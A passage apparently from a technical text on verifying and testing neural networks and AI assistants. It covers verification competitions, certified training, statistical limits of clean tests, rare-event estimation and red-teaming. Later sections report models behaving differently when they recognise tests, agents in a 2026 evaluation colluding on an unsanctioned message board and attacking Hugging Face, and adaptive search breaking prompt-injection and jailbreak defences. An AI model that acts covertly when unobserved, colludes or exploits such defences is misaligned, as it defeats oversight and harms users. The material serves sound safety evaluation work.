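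The totals exaggerate the difference, since SuperSimple appears in the results for only 16 of the 24 benchmarks. The winner found 375 of its proofs on the other eight. The organisers left out any tool that timed out on every instance of a benchmark, so it is unclear whether SuperSimple failed to run on those eight or ran without success. On the 16 shared benchmarks, the winner found 1,607 proofs and SuperSimple found 544, still only about a third as many.

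The results also allow a direct count of false alarms on the benchmarks where α,β-CROWN settled every instance. Assuming its verdicts are correct, the number of true properties in these benchmarks is known, and each one that SuperSimple failed to prove is a false alarm.

| Benchmark | True properties | Proved by SuperSimple | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malware classification | 121 | 120 | 1 |
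| Digits under realistic distortions | 64 | 53 | 11 |
| ACAS Xu | 139 | 54 | 85 |
| Sentence classification | 418 | 161 | 257 |
| Aircraft taxiing | 59 | 14 | 45 |
| Databases and video streaming | 194 | 26 | 168 |

The false-alarm rate ranges from under 1% to 87%, so a rate measured on one kind of network is a poor guide to the rate on another. On the malware classifiers, splitting was almost unnecessary. On ACAS Xu, bounds alone failed to prove 61% of the true properties, even though the networks are tiny by current standards. Their specifications cover wide ranges of distance and angle, which leave many ReLUs undecided.

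Splitting accounts for only part of the difference. SuperSimple ran on ordinary processors, and the winner, α,β-CROWN, also has other ways of tightening its bounds. On two of the image benchmarks, SuperSimple proved no instances, while α,β-CROWN proved 127 and 139. However, the α,β-CROWN team had designed those benchmarks and removed every instance that plain CROWN could prove.

### Training networks to be verifiable

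Developers can change the network instead of improving the verifier. Certified training produces networks on which simple bounds work well, but it usually makes the networks less accurate.

Ordinary training adjusts a network's weights to reduce its loss, a number that measures how wrong its answers are on the training examples. Certified training, as Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026) describe it in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, considers a box around each training image that contains every image within a small distance. Interval analysis gives the worst scores that the network might produce anywhere in the box, and the training program computes a loss, L_ver, from them. No image in the box can have a higher loss than L_ver, so reducing L_ver lowers the limit on the real worst-case loss.

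The original version of the method minimises

κ · L + (1 − κ) · L_ver,

where *L* is the ordinary loss and κ is a number between 0 and 1. A high κ favours accuracy and a low κ favours provability. A newer method, MTL-IBP, replaces *L* with L_adv, the loss on the worst image that an attack can find in the box. The attack may miss the worst image, so L_adv can be too low, while the intervals can make L_ver too high. A weighted average of the two may come closer to the true worst case than either does.

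L_ver reduces accuracy because it also penalises outputs that the network could never produce. Suppose a developer trained the absolute-value network to keep its output at or below 1. The output already stays within that limit, but interval analysis gives an upper bound of 2, so training would shrink the weights until the bound also fell to 1. The resulting network would be easy to verify but would no longer compute the absolute value. In larger networks, the same penalty rules out many useful combinations of weights.

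The most successful training methods still use intervals rather than tighter bounds. Training also affects the speed of exact verifiers. Salman and colleagues mention one that was fast on networks trained with a convex relaxation and much slower on normally trained ones.

Kaulen contributed a benchmark of certifiably trained networks to the 2026 competition, and Ladner and colleagues report the results for its six image classifiers. Standard accuracy is accuracy on unaltered test images. Certified accuracy is the share of test images for which a verifier can prove that the network's label stays correct when every pixel changes by up to a given amount. The verifier α,β-CROWN was run on 10,000 test images for each network, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. Results for four of the six networks are shown here.

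| Images and largest change per pixel | Network | Standard accuracy | Certified accuracy | Timeouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CNN-7 | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | CNN-7 | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | CNN-7 | 41.21% | 27.81% | 2.36% |

Across all six networks, 2,994 of the 60,000 tasks timed out. At 1,000 seconds each, they used about five weeks of computing time without producing a result.

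For the network in the top row, certified accuracy is 17.5 percentage points below standard accuracy. Timeouts account for at most 6.58 of those points. The other 11 or so must come from images that the network labels correctly but misclassifies after a small change, so most of the gap is due to a weakness of the network and not to false alarms. With changes of up to 8/255, false alarms matter even less, since only 1.34% of tasks timed out.

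Depending on how many of the unsettled images are robust, the true share of robust images is between 60.28% and 74.61% for the wide network and between 66.04% and 72.62% for the narrower one. The narrower network has the higher certified accuracy, but the wide one may be more robust.

Attacks can lower the upper end of such a range. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) reports both certified accuracy and attack accuracy, which is the share of images still classified correctly under a standard set of attacks. The true share of robust images is at least the certified accuracy, which comes from over-approximation, and at most the attack accuracy, which comes from testing.

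How much accuracy a developer must give up depends on tuning. Kaulen and colleagues ran an automatic search over the settings of several methods and recorded the best combinations of standard and certified accuracy. These beat the published results in nearly every case. With CROWN-IBP, a method from 2020, they gained almost 6 points of standard accuracy on CIFAR-10 for pixel changes of up to 2/255. At 8/255, however, they found only marginal progress since researchers introduced interval-based training in 2018. Published figures also tend to be too high, because researchers commonly tune settings on the same images they use for the final test. When Kaulen and colleagues tuned on separate images, every method did worse.

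Longer time limits don't help much either. Cutting the limit on CIFAR-10 from 1,000 seconds to 100 reduced the total verification time for MTL-IBP at 2/255 from 1,311 hours to 208, and the best combinations stayed the same. The paper suggests that researchers should aim for networks that need little computing to verify, instead of using ever more computing to prove a few extra cases.

### Lessons from ordinary software

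Engineers have struggled for much longer with false alarms when checking ordinary programs. The best-known success is Astrée, an analyser that Patrick Cousot and colleagues developed in Paris. It checks C programs for run-time errors, such as division by zero, arithmetic overflow or reading past the end of an array.

Blanchet, Cousot and colleagues describe using Astrée on a 132,000-line control program in *A Static Analyzer for Large Safety-Critical Software* (2003). The analyser they started from raised 1,200 false alarms. They traced the alarms to their causes and added what the analysis was missing, until only 11 remained, or as few as 3 on some versions of the program. Later in 2003, the team announced that Astrée had proved the primary flight control software of the Airbus A340 free of run-time errors, with no false alarms.

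Digital filters show what this specialisation involved. Flight software uses them to smooth sensor readings, and each new value depends on the previous two:

xₙ = a·xₙ₋₁ − b·xₙ₋₂ + inputₙ.

The values in a stable filter stay within fixed limits, but interval analysis loses the relation between successive values. The limits it computes may therefore grow on every pass through the loop until it reports an overflow that can never happen. The team added a domain of ellipses, which describe pairs of successive values. For a suitable ellipse, one step of the filter takes every pair inside the ellipse to another pair inside it, which proves that the values stay bounded forever.

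Astrée also benefited from the way engineers write such software. The programs have a simple main loop and do not use recursion or request memory while running, two of the hardest things to analyse. The same analyser would not have these advantages on a web browser or an office program.

Most developers do not have a team of researchers to remove their false alarms. Bessey, Block and colleagues (2010), who sold the commercial bug-finding tool Coverity, report in *A Few Billion Lines of Code Later* that, in their experience, people began to ignore the tool once more than about 30% of its reports were false. Developers who no longer trusted it could then dismiss complicated but real bugs as false alarms, and so trust it even less. Johnson, Song and colleagues (2013) interviewed 20 developers for *Why Don't Software Developers Use Static Analysis Tools to Find Bugs?* and also found that false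 alarms, along with the way warnings were presented, discouraged people from using the tools.

This is the main argument for making tools deliberately unsound. Coverity skips code that it cannot analyse well and suppresses warnings that are likely to be wrong. It misses some bugs as a result, but developers read and fix the ones it reports. A sound analyser that lists the same bugs among thousands of false alarms may leave the software no safer. A tired reader may also dismiss a real alarm by mistake, and one such mistake invalidates the proof.

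*In Defense of Soundiness* (Livshits, Sridharan and colleagues, 2015) says that almost nobody achieves full soundness on large modern programs. Many languages let a program build new code from text and run it, or choose which function to call by looking up its name. A sound analyser has to assume that such a call could do nearly anything, so after a few of them it can prove very little. Practical tools therefore handle most of the language soundly and ignore a few troublesome features. The paper calls such tools "soundy" and asks their makers to state exactly what the tools ignore.

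The usual reply is that finding bugs and ruling them out are different jobs. A tool that skips part of the language may be excellent at finding bugs, but a report of no bugs is no more a guarantee than a clean test run. An attacker can look for weaknesses in the features the tool ignores. To support a claim about all cases, somebody has to deal with those features separately, and a clear list of them makes this possible. For example, if a tool ignores code built from text, its result still holds for every program that contains no such code, and a much simpler check can confirm that a program contains none. Programmers can also agree not to use the feature at all, as flight software developers do with recursion.

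## What a run of clean tests supports

Suppose a tester runs the office assistant *n* times on independent random inputs and sees no failures. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of such a clean result is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The tester can find the rate at which this chance drops to 5% and rule out anything higher:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. For 30 runs, the exact limit is 9.5%, and for 1,000 runs it is 0.30%. At 99% confidence, the limit is about 4.6/n. Statisticians call the 95% version the rule of three. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, drug companies have to use it to put an upper limit on the risk of a side effect that never appeared in their trials.

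A million clean runs therefore still allow a failure rate of up to 3 per million. If people use the assistant ten million times a day, that is up to 30 failures a day. Lowering that limit to one failure a year would take about 11 billion clean runs, three times as many as users make in a year.

The absolute-value network outputs *y*, the absolute value of an input between −1 and 1, so the claim "*y* is at most 0.999" is false for one input in 1,000. A tester who draws 1,000 inputs uniformly has a 37% chance (0.999¹⁰⁰⁰) of seeing no violation. In that case the rule of three gives an upper limit of 0.3% on the violation rate, which is correct because the true rate is 0.1%.

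The rule uses only the number of runs. In *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, Winkler, Smith and Fryback argue for a Bayesian calculation that starts from what people already know, and they warn that trying to be conservative can backfire. They also point out that priors meant to express ignorance can give different estimates. After 1,000 clean runs, one common prior of this kind gives an expected failure rate of 1 in 1,002 and another gives 1 in 2,002. A good record from earlier versions of the assistant could justify a lower estimate, but only if the new version is similar enough.

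### The limits of reliability testing

Aviation engineers ran into these numbers decades ago. A common requirement for critical systems on airliners is less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. This may sound excessive, but Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, note that it still leaves about a 10% chance of such a failure in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years. They then consider someone who knows nothing about a system except that it has run for *t*₀ hours without failing. For this person, the chance that it will run for another *t* hours without failing is

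t₀/(t₀ + t).

After *t*₀ clean hours, there is an even chance of another *t*₀ clean hours. To have an even chance of a billion clean hours, the tester must first observe a billion clean hours, which takes 114,000 years.

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) reach the same conclusion for a system allowed to fail once in a billion ten-hour flights. A single copy would run for about 1.14 million years, on average, before failing. With 10,000 copies running at once, the first failure would still take about 114 years on average.

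One shortcut engineers tried was to fix each fault as it appeared and extrapolate from the falling failure rate. Butler and Finelli fitted such a model to a program that failed on 98% of inputs after the first fix and on 0.08% after the sixth. The model predicted that programmers would have to remove 23 faults, and that finding the 23rd alone would take about 340,000 years. Later faults take longer to find because the ones that cause the most failures tend to appear first. Littlewood and Strigini cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running. A fix can also introduce a new fault, so the count of clean runs has to start again.

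Another shortcut was to have separate teams write versions of the same program and let the versions vote. If two versions each failed independently on one input in 10,000, they would fail together on one in 100 million. The benefit was much smaller in experiments, partly because inputs that make one team's program fail are often hard for the others too.

According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the international safety standard IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing for the most critical software but accepts that such tests can hardly ever demonstrate extremely high reliability.

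Cheap computing has made very large test runs more feasible. For a controller that handles ten inputs a second, Butler and Finelli's requirement allows one failure in 3.6 × 10¹⁴ inputs, so the rule of three calls for about 10¹⁵ clean tests. A cluster that could run a small network a billion times a second would finish in under two weeks. But testers would also need a way to check 10¹⁵ answers, and the test inputs would have to match real flights extremely closely. If the tests left out a situation that makes up one in a trillion real inputs, and the controller always failed in it, the true failure rate would be hundreds of times the permitted one.

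### From clean tests to a claim about use

The claim "the failure rate in use is below 3/n" depends on four premises:

- The test inputs come from the same distribution as the inputs in use.
- The runs are independent.
- The system behaves in tests as it does in use.
- The grader, meaning the person or program that checks each run, notices every failure.

Users may send the assistant requests that its testers rarely tried. Littlewood and Strigini point out that the same operating system can be far more reliable at one site than at another, and they knew of no way to predict a program's reliability in one environment from tests in another. Drawing test inputs from records of real use partly addresses this problem.

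Clean tests can still limit the failure rate when the test inputs differ somewhat from those in use. If no input is more than *k* times as likely in use as in the tests, the failure rate in use is at most *k* times the rate in the tests, so the limit becomes 3k/n. With *k* = 10 and a million clean runs, the limit is 30 failures per million. This does not help against an attacker, who can send an email that had practically no chance of appearing in the tests.

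Test runs are often not independent, so counting them can overstate the evidence. Suppose a tester makes 1,000 prompts by inserting names and dates into 20 templates. If the assistant treats all prompts from one template alike, the tester has in effect run 20 tests, and the upper limit on the failure rate is 14% instead of 0.3%. Counting templates instead of prompts corrects this, as long as the templates are a random sample.

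Agents can also influence one another. In July 2026, agents in an OpenAI cybersecurity evaluation attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR, an independent evaluator, found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board (*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, 2026). Their runs therefore can't be counted as 1,200 independent tests.

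One good answer also doesn't show that a model handles a prompt reliably. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly and colleagues (2026) gave 18 models 544 questions that people find easy. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, but averaged only 86% when they had to be right across repeated tries and close variants of each question. Testing each prompt once can give a fair estimate of the average failure rate, but it doesn't show which prompts are risky. If an assistant gets a task right 97% of the time and its errors are independent, it has a 54% chance of getting the task right on all 20 working days of a month.

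The premise that a system behaves normally in tests is especially doubtful for language models, because they can often recognise a test, an ability researchers call evaluation awareness. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham, Edkins and colleagues, 2025) measured this ability with 1,000 prompts and transcripts, some from tests and some from real use. Gemini 2.5 Pro rated a random test as more test-like than a random real interaction 83% of the time. Guessing would give 50%, and the human baseline was 92%.

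Recognising a test can change what a model does. Schoen and colleagues (2025), in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, trained OpenAI's o3 to avoid covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule. The rate of covert actions in their tests fell from 13% to 0.4%. But they found that models acted covertly less often when they believed they were being tested, so better recognition of tests may explain part of the fall. METR concluded that the agents' main motive in the 2026 attack on Hugging Face seemed to be to learn how the evaluation's scoring worked.

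Suppose the assistant recognises 90% of tests and always behaves well in those. Only the other 10% provide evidence about ordinary use, which is 100,000 runs out of a million. If the assistant mistakes a share *s* of *n* clean tests for real use, the upper limit on its failure rate is 3/(*sn*). Testers can raise *s* by building tests from real transcripts or by checking live use, but they seldom know its value. Asking the assistant is unreliable because it may not answer honestly.

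Finally, graders miss some failures. When a trial reports no side effects, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises medical reviewers to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked, how many patients they studied and for how long. A simple program can check whether the assistant deleted a file, but even a careful reader may not notice that the assistant's summary of a contract omits an important clause. If the grader catches a share *r* of failures, the limit is 3/(rn). Testers can estimate *r* by planting known failures among the transcripts, although planted failures may be easier to spot than real ones.

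If these shares apply equally to every kind of failure, the corrections multiply, and the limit becomes

3k/(s · r · n).

With *k* = 10, *s* = 0.1 and *r* = 0.5, a million clean runs could still mean up to 600 failures per million uses. At ten million uses a day, that is up to 6,000 failures a day instead of 30.

### Sets that contain most outputs

Besides counting failures, a tester can use a sample for conformal prediction, which builds a set that probably contains the network's output for a new input. The tester chooses a probability distribution over the inputs, draws *m* of them, and scores each by how far the network's output is from a reference value. The tester then takes one of the highest scores, the ℓ-th smallest of the *m*, as the threshold.

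In *Probabilistic Robustness Analysis in High Dimensional Space*, Hashemi, Sasaki and colleagues (2025) guarantee with confidence 1 − *B* that at least a share 1 − ε of new inputs from the same distribution will score no higher than the threshold. *B* is the probability that a random number from a beta distribution with parameters ℓ and m + 1 − ℓ is below 1 − ε. If the threshold is the largest score, *B* equals (1 − ε)ᵐ, the formula for a clean run of tests.

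*NNV3* (Tumlin, Sasaki and colleagues, 2026) describes NNV, a verification tool from Vanderbilt University that offers this method alongside sound analysis. For 99.9% coverage with 99.9% confidence, NNV draws 9,230 samples per property, the smallest number that works if the threshold is the second-largest score. If the threshold were the largest score, 6,905 samples would be enough.

On the absolute-value network, the second-largest of 9,230 random outputs would typically be about 0.9998, so conformal prediction would give the range [0, 0.9998]. The true range is [0, 1], and interval analysis gave [0, 2]. A tool that relied on the conformal range would accept the false claim that *y* is at most 0.9999.

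The method becomes more useful on large networks, where sound analysis may never finish. But a network that labels every pixel of an image has many outputs. If the tester makes a separate 99.9% claim for each of 1,000 pixels and adds up the error probabilities, the total is 100% and no guarantee remains. A single score for all the outputs avoids this but can produce a very loose box.

One way to tighten the box is to combine both kinds of analysis. The tester trains a small substitute network to imitate the large one and computes a sound over-approximation of the substitute's outputs. Conformal prediction then bounds the difference between the two networks, and the tester enlarges the over-approximation by that amount. Hashemi and colleagues found that analysing the substitute took too much time and memory when every pixel of an image could change. They replaced the substitute with a "clipping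 block", which needs no training and is built from the smallest convex region around a sample of the large network's outputs.

Tumlin and colleagues used NNV's version to verify three properties of an object detector, each in about two minutes. They state that the resulting set "is not an over-approximation" and may leave out some outputs, so an attacker needs only one input from the uncovered 0.1%.

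The 2026 competition gave "holds" verdicts the same score whether they came from proofs or from samples. NNV and its Python successor, n2v, both entered with conformal methods available. The totals in Ladner and colleagues do not separate proofs from sampled results, so some of NNV's 1,028 "holds" verdicts may be probabilistic. Neither NNV nor n2v appears in the list of incorrect results, but that list omits any wrong "holds" verdict for which no tool found a counterexample. SobolBox, which searches sampled points for the extremes of a network's output, reported 204 "holds" verdicts that are "high-confidence but unsound" according to the tool's own description.

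All of these guarantees assume that future inputs come from the sampled distribution. *Statistical Reachability Analysis of Stochastic Cyber-Physical Systems under Distribution Shift* (2024) uses robust conformal inference, which enlarges the set to allow for a change in the distribution up to a limit that the user must specify.

Testers can certify a language model's failure rate over a distribution of prompts. They write a program that generates prompts, for example by combining requests, tones and opening sentences from long lists. They grade the model's answers to a random sample of these prompts and compute an upper confidence limit on the failure rate. With two failures in 1,000 prompts, the 95% limit is 0.63%. This limit covers the billions of prompts the program could generate, but it applies to real users only to the extent that the generated prompts resemble theirs.

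### Estimating failures too rare to observe

A clean run of 65,000 tests cannot distinguish a failure rate of one in a million from one in a billion. Importance sampling makes this possible by drawing more inputs from where failures are likely and correcting for the oversampling. If *D* gives an input *x* probability *p*(*x*) and the tester draws it with probability *q*(*x*), a failure on *x* counts as *p*(*x*)/*q*(*x*) instead of 1.

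For the claim that *y* is at most 0.999, the tester could draw only inputs whose absolute value exceeds 0.9. These make up a tenth of the range, so each violation counts as 0.1. About 1% of the draws violate the claim, so the estimated violation rate is 0.1 × 0.01, or 0.001, which is correct. The chance of seeing no violation in 1,000 draws falls from 37% to about 0.004%. This works only because the tester already knows roughly where the violations are.

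In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) tested such methods on transformers with one, two and four layers. They defined eight input distributions, such as random English words or fragments of Python code, in which each token (a word or piece of a word) is independent of the others. Each method estimated how often a model would choose a particular next token. The true probabilities were between one in a billion and one in 100,000, which Wu and Hilton measured by running each model on about 4.3 billion inputs. They allowed each estimation method only 65,536 runs.

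The importance sampling methods searched for inputs likely to produce the target token, using the model's gradients, which show how a change in the input affects that token's score. Another method, which didn't need to find such an input, split the model's internal activations into two parts, treated the parts as independent, and recombined them in every possible way, so that *n* real samples gave *n*² artificial ones. Both approaches beat ordinary sampling, and importance sampling generally did best.

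These results have a serious limitation, because the researchers adjusted each method's estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities. They did this because the methods often returned an estimate of exactly zero, for which the accuracy measure is undefined. Parulekar and Liu (2026) object in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* that a tester who already knew the true probabilities would not need the estimates.

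Parulekar and Liu propose a measure that can handle zeros and a new estimator that approaches the rare event in stages. At each stage, the estimator keeps the activations that come closest to producing the target token, then generates new ones similar to them, using an approximate model of how activations vary. If each of nine stages keeps one activation in ten, the final probability is 0.1⁹, or one in a billion.

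The best estimator depended on how heavily underestimates were penalised relative to overestimates. Wu and Hilton's measure gives a loss of 6.7 for an estimate ten times too low, but only 1.4 for one ten times too high. When underestimates were penalised much more, the older recombination method could do best because it tended to overestimate. When the two errors were penalised about equally, the new estimator did better on the one-layer and four-layer models and roughly tied on the two-layer one. These experiments do not show that the methods work on a full-size assistant, whose input distribution is also much harder to write down.

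### Forecasting from the riskiest prompts

A model that refuses a dangerous request 99 times in 100 will usually pass a single test, just like a model that always refuses. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) therefore measure each prompt's elicitation probability, which is how likely it is to produce the unwanted behaviour, even if it has not done so yet. They then extrapolate from the prompts where this probability is highest.

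Their method assumes that, for the most dangerous prompts, −log *Q*(*n*) follows a power law in *n*, where *Q*(*n*) is the elicitation probability that only one prompt in *n* exceeds. Each tenfold increase in *n* therefore multiplies −log *Q*(*n*) by the same factor. Suppose the riskiest prompt in 100 has an elicitation probability of 10⁻⁶, and the riskiest in 1,000 has 10⁻⁴. Then −log₁₀ *Q*(*n*) has fallen by a third, from 6 to 4, so the forecast for 10,000 prompts is about 10⁻²·⁷, or 1 in 460, and the forecast for 100,000 is about 1 in 60. In practice, the researchers fit the power law to the ten highest elicitation probabilities in the test set.

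They tried this on prompts that ask Claude models for instructions for making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. In most of these experiments, they measured the probability of a specific harmful answer, which a model can compute without generating text. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the highest probability among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value, compared with 72% across all the test sizes they tried.

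The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores. In a smaller experiment, the researchers sampled complete answers and checked them for a keyword that would make the instructions useful. In 75% of cases, the method correctly predicted when some prompt would succeed more than half the time.

A factor of ten is a large error for a safety requirement, but the forecast can still give a warning that a clean test result would not. Jones and colleagues extrapolated by at most a factor of 1,000, and their method assumes that prompts in use come from the same distribution as the test prompts. Their simulated attackers did not adapt to the model's answers, although real attackers can.

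## Red-teaming and automated search for failures

Red-teaming is a deliberate search, by people or programs, for inputs that make a system fail. It looks for the worst case, whereas random testing estimates how often failures happen. A red team therefore skips ordinary requests and concentrates on those most likely to cause a failure. A single email that makes the office assistant delete a file is enough to refute the claim that it never deletes files.

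A search that finds nothing is harder to interpret. The rule of three needs independent draws from a known distribution, but a red team chooses each attempt based on the last, and a thousand attempts may all be variations on one idea. Dividing 3 by the number of attempts is therefore meaningless. The strength of the evidence depends on how likely the search was to find a flaw if one existed, which testers rarely know. Suppose a tester thinks there is an even chance that the assistant has a certain kind of flaw, and hires a red team that finds 90% of such flaws. If the team finds nothing, the chance of a flaw falls to 9%. If the team finds only 10% of such flaws, the chance falls only to 47%.

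### How a search uses feedback

Search works better than random sampling when failed attempts indicate where to look next. For example, 1,000 random inputs would probably fail to refute the false claim that the absolute-value network's output never exceeds 0.9999. A search that starts at x = 0.3 and moves in steps of 0.1, always in the direction that raises the output, reaches x = 1 in seven steps and refutes the claim.

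The network y = ReLU(x) − 2 ReLU(x − ½) is harder to search. Its output peaks at x = ½ but is zero for every negative input, so a search that starts at a negative input has no slope to follow. Starting from several points solves the problem here. But for the agent that fails on one prompt in 10⁵⁰, if the other prompts give no clue to the bad one, any search is no better than guessing.

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, describe most attacks on language models as one loop: propose inputs, score the results, and use the best inputs to propose more. Search methods differ mainly in where the proposals come from.

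Gradient-based search uses the network's weights to calculate how a small change to the input would alter the score. It works very well on images because pixels can change by tiny amounts. Text changes only in whole tokens, and a small change of wording can have large, unpredictable effects. One well-known method makes 512 queries at each of 500 steps, or 256,000 in total, to optimise 20 tokens. Nasr and colleagues still consider such methods unreliable for language models.

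Evolutionary search keeps the most successful prompts, varies them and discards the rest, so it needs a score for each prompt but not access to the target model's weights. In model-driven search, a second language model writes the prompts, and reinforcement learning can adjust that second model's weights to make successful prompts more likely. People can also search for failures themselves. For image classifiers, algorithms that need little compute have long been better than people at finding failures, but Nasr and colleagues report that expert humans routinely beat the algorithms on language models.

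Even a simple search can find most known failures. The baseline tool SuperSimple, which uses a standard gradient-based attack, found 1,007 valid counterexamples in the main track of the 2026 verification competition, compared with 1,182 for the winner, α,β-CROWN. On the small ACAS Xu networks, however, it found only 38 of the 47 known violations, so a tester who approved every property for which it found no counterexample would have approved nine false ones.

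### Treating a failed search as a proof

One entrant in the competition, SobolBox, does approve properties in this way. It is a falsifier, a tool that only searches for counterexamples. Kaulen and colleagues describe the 2025 version as spreading sample points evenly over the permitted inputs, then using an optimiser to push the most extreme outputs further. This gives a range of outputs that the network can produce. If nothing in that range violates the property, SobolBox reports "safe". Its range lies inside the true range, whereas an over-approximation contains the true range, so SobolBox can miss a violation but does not raise false alarms the way interval analysis does.

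The organisers published the 2025 results under two rules. Under exact checking, a counterexample counted only if it violated the specification when the organisers ran the network on it. The other rule allowed errors of up to 10⁻⁶, because the same counterexample can produce slightly different outputs on different hardware. The other six tools in the table use over-approximation, although NNV can also use conformal prediction.

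| Tool | "Safe" verdicts credited, exact rule | Errors, exact rule | "Safe" verdicts credited, with tolerance | Errors, with tolerance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SobolBox | 1,122 | 55 | 740 | 437 |
| CORA | 926 | 2 | 908 | 20 |
| NNV | 747 | 0 | 728 | 19 |
| NeuralSAT | 1,382 | 5 | 1,370 | 17 |
| PyRAT | 1,074 | 0 | 1,072 | 2 |
| nnenum | 810 | 0 | 810 | 0 |
| α,β-CROWN | 1,493 | 0 | 1,493 | 0 |

SobolBox has by far the most errors under either rule. If every error was a wrong "safe" verdict, about 5% of its "safe" verdicts were wrong under exact checking and 37% with the tolerance.

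SobolBox's errors under exact checking may not all be wrong "safe" verdicts, because the organisers also count a claimed violation without a valid counterexample as an error. It made 33 errors on Manino's logical formulas, 21 on sentence classification and one on ACAS Xu. The 33 may be violation claims of this kind. Half of Manino's 100 properties are true, yet SobolBox received no credit for calling any of them safe, which would be strange if it had been calling false ones safe. Without those 33, its error rates would be about 2% and 35%.

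The tolerance added 382 errors, all in sentence classification. SobolBox had reported about 816 of the 1,080 properties there as safe, and the organisers marked 403 of these verdicts as wrong, up from 21.

In their report on the 2026 competition, Ladner and colleagues object that applying a tolerance to the constraints changes the problem. For example, the absolute-value network's output never exceeds 1 for inputs between −1 and 1. But if inputs may fall outside those limits by up to 10⁻⁶, then x = 1.0000005 counts as a valid input, and its output is above 1. A verifier could correctly prove the original property while another tool received credit for a counterexample to the relaxed one.

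Exact checking sometimes credited contradictory verdicts on the same property. On 1,080 sentence-classification properties, it credited SobolBox with 795 "safe" verdicts and α,β-CROWN with 647 violations, so at least 362 properties must have earned credit for both answers. Exact checking also missed real errors. On a benchmark designed to contain only false properties, it credited 30 "safe" verdicts from CORA and NeuralSAT, and checking with the tolerance caught all 30.

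The true number of wrong verdicts on sentence classification is therefore probably between 21 and 403. The upper end seems more realistic for practical purposes, because if any of the 382 disputed properties are true, they hold only by a margin of about a millionth, which offers little assurance.

For 2026, the organisers required a counterexample's input to satisfy the specification exactly. If its output missed the violation by no more than 10⁻⁴, the tool kept its points, but the counterexample could not be used to mark another tool's proof as wrong. SobolBox then had only 2 errors, with 204 credited "safe" verdicts and 355 counterexamples.

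Part of this improvement came from giving fewer verdicts. SobolBox called nothing safe on the two benchmarks that had produced 54 of its 55 errors under exact checking. Its developer, Sarthak Das, had added a mode for yes-or-no inputs that never reports "safe", because a random search cannot prove that a property holds everywhere. The search also became more effective on Manino's formulas, finding 49 of the 50 violations, up from 10 the year before. On sentence classification, it found only 203 of the 662 violations that α,β-CROWN found. If SobolBox had called the properties safe wherever it found no violation, more than half of those verdicts would have been wrong.

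### Adaptive attacks on language models

Developers of language models often invite the public to attack their models. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Andy Zou and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition in which participants made 1.8 million attempts to make 22 AI agents break their rules, and more than 60,000 succeeded. That is about one in 30, but it is not a failure rate for ordinary use, because the participants were trying to make the agents fail. An attacker who made 100 independent attempts at these odds would have about a 97% chance of at least one success.

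Researchers have usually tested defences against such attacks on a fixed list of known attack prompts. This makes a defence look better than it is, since its designers know the list and a real attacker can study the defence. Nasr and colleagues, including researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, re-tested 12 published defences with attacks adapted to each one. Some were meant to stop jailbreaks, in which users try to get a model to break its developer's rules. Others were meant to stop prompt injections, in which a third party hides instructions in something the model reads, such as an email.

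For each defence, the researchers chose the kind of search that seemed most promising and gave it plenty of computing power. They also ran a competition with over 500 human participants. The original papers had mostly reported attack success rates near zero, but the adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, and none of the 12 was robust. The researchers checked the successful attacks by hand to make sure they had not merely exploited flaws in the scoring program.

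Two of the defences change how the model receives its instructions. Spotlighting uses special markers to separate trusted text from the rest, and Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text so that the model still follows it. On a benchmark for tool-using agents, fixed attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time, but an evolutionary search succeeded against both defences more than 95% of the time. Human participants found 265 successful attacks on Spotlighting and 178 on Prompt Sandwiching. Repeating the user's request does little good if the attacker can make the model treat the malicious task as part of that request.

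A third defence, RPO, adds text that an optimiser has tuned to block harmful answers. A model-driven search beat it 98% of the time and a gradient-based search 96% of the time. The designers had tuned the text against earlier attacks, including automated ones, but this did not protect the model from new attacks.

The researchers tested the defences on different benchmarks, so these percentages are not a reliable way to rank them. A success rate of 95% means that in 95% of the test cases, the search eventually found a hostile message that worked, not that 95% of hostile messages work.

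Nasr and colleagues argue that security engineers normally assume an attacker who knows the design and has ample resources, and that by this standard a defence is not secure if a cluster of graphics processors can break it in 24 hours. One could object that this gives attackers too many advantages. The study did not try to measure how hard each defence was to break, and a defence that takes a day of computing to break may still stop most casual attempts. But the standard seems right for the office assistant, because an attacker who spends a day perfecting one email can send it to a million assistants.

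The study also shows that a failed search for attacks can be weak evidence that a defence works. The original papers presented a dozen defences as having survived red-teaming, but most had survived only weak attacks. The adaptive attacks may not be the strongest possible either, so surviving them would be better evidence for a defence but still not proof.

### Searching across several tools

An agent can also fail through a combination of steps that each look harmless. Suppose the office assistant can also run programs. A user asks it to fix a software problem, so it searches the web for a solution, downloads a file, saves it and runs it. Every step serves the request, but whoever wrote the file now controls the user's computer. Testing each tool separately could easily miss this kind of failure.

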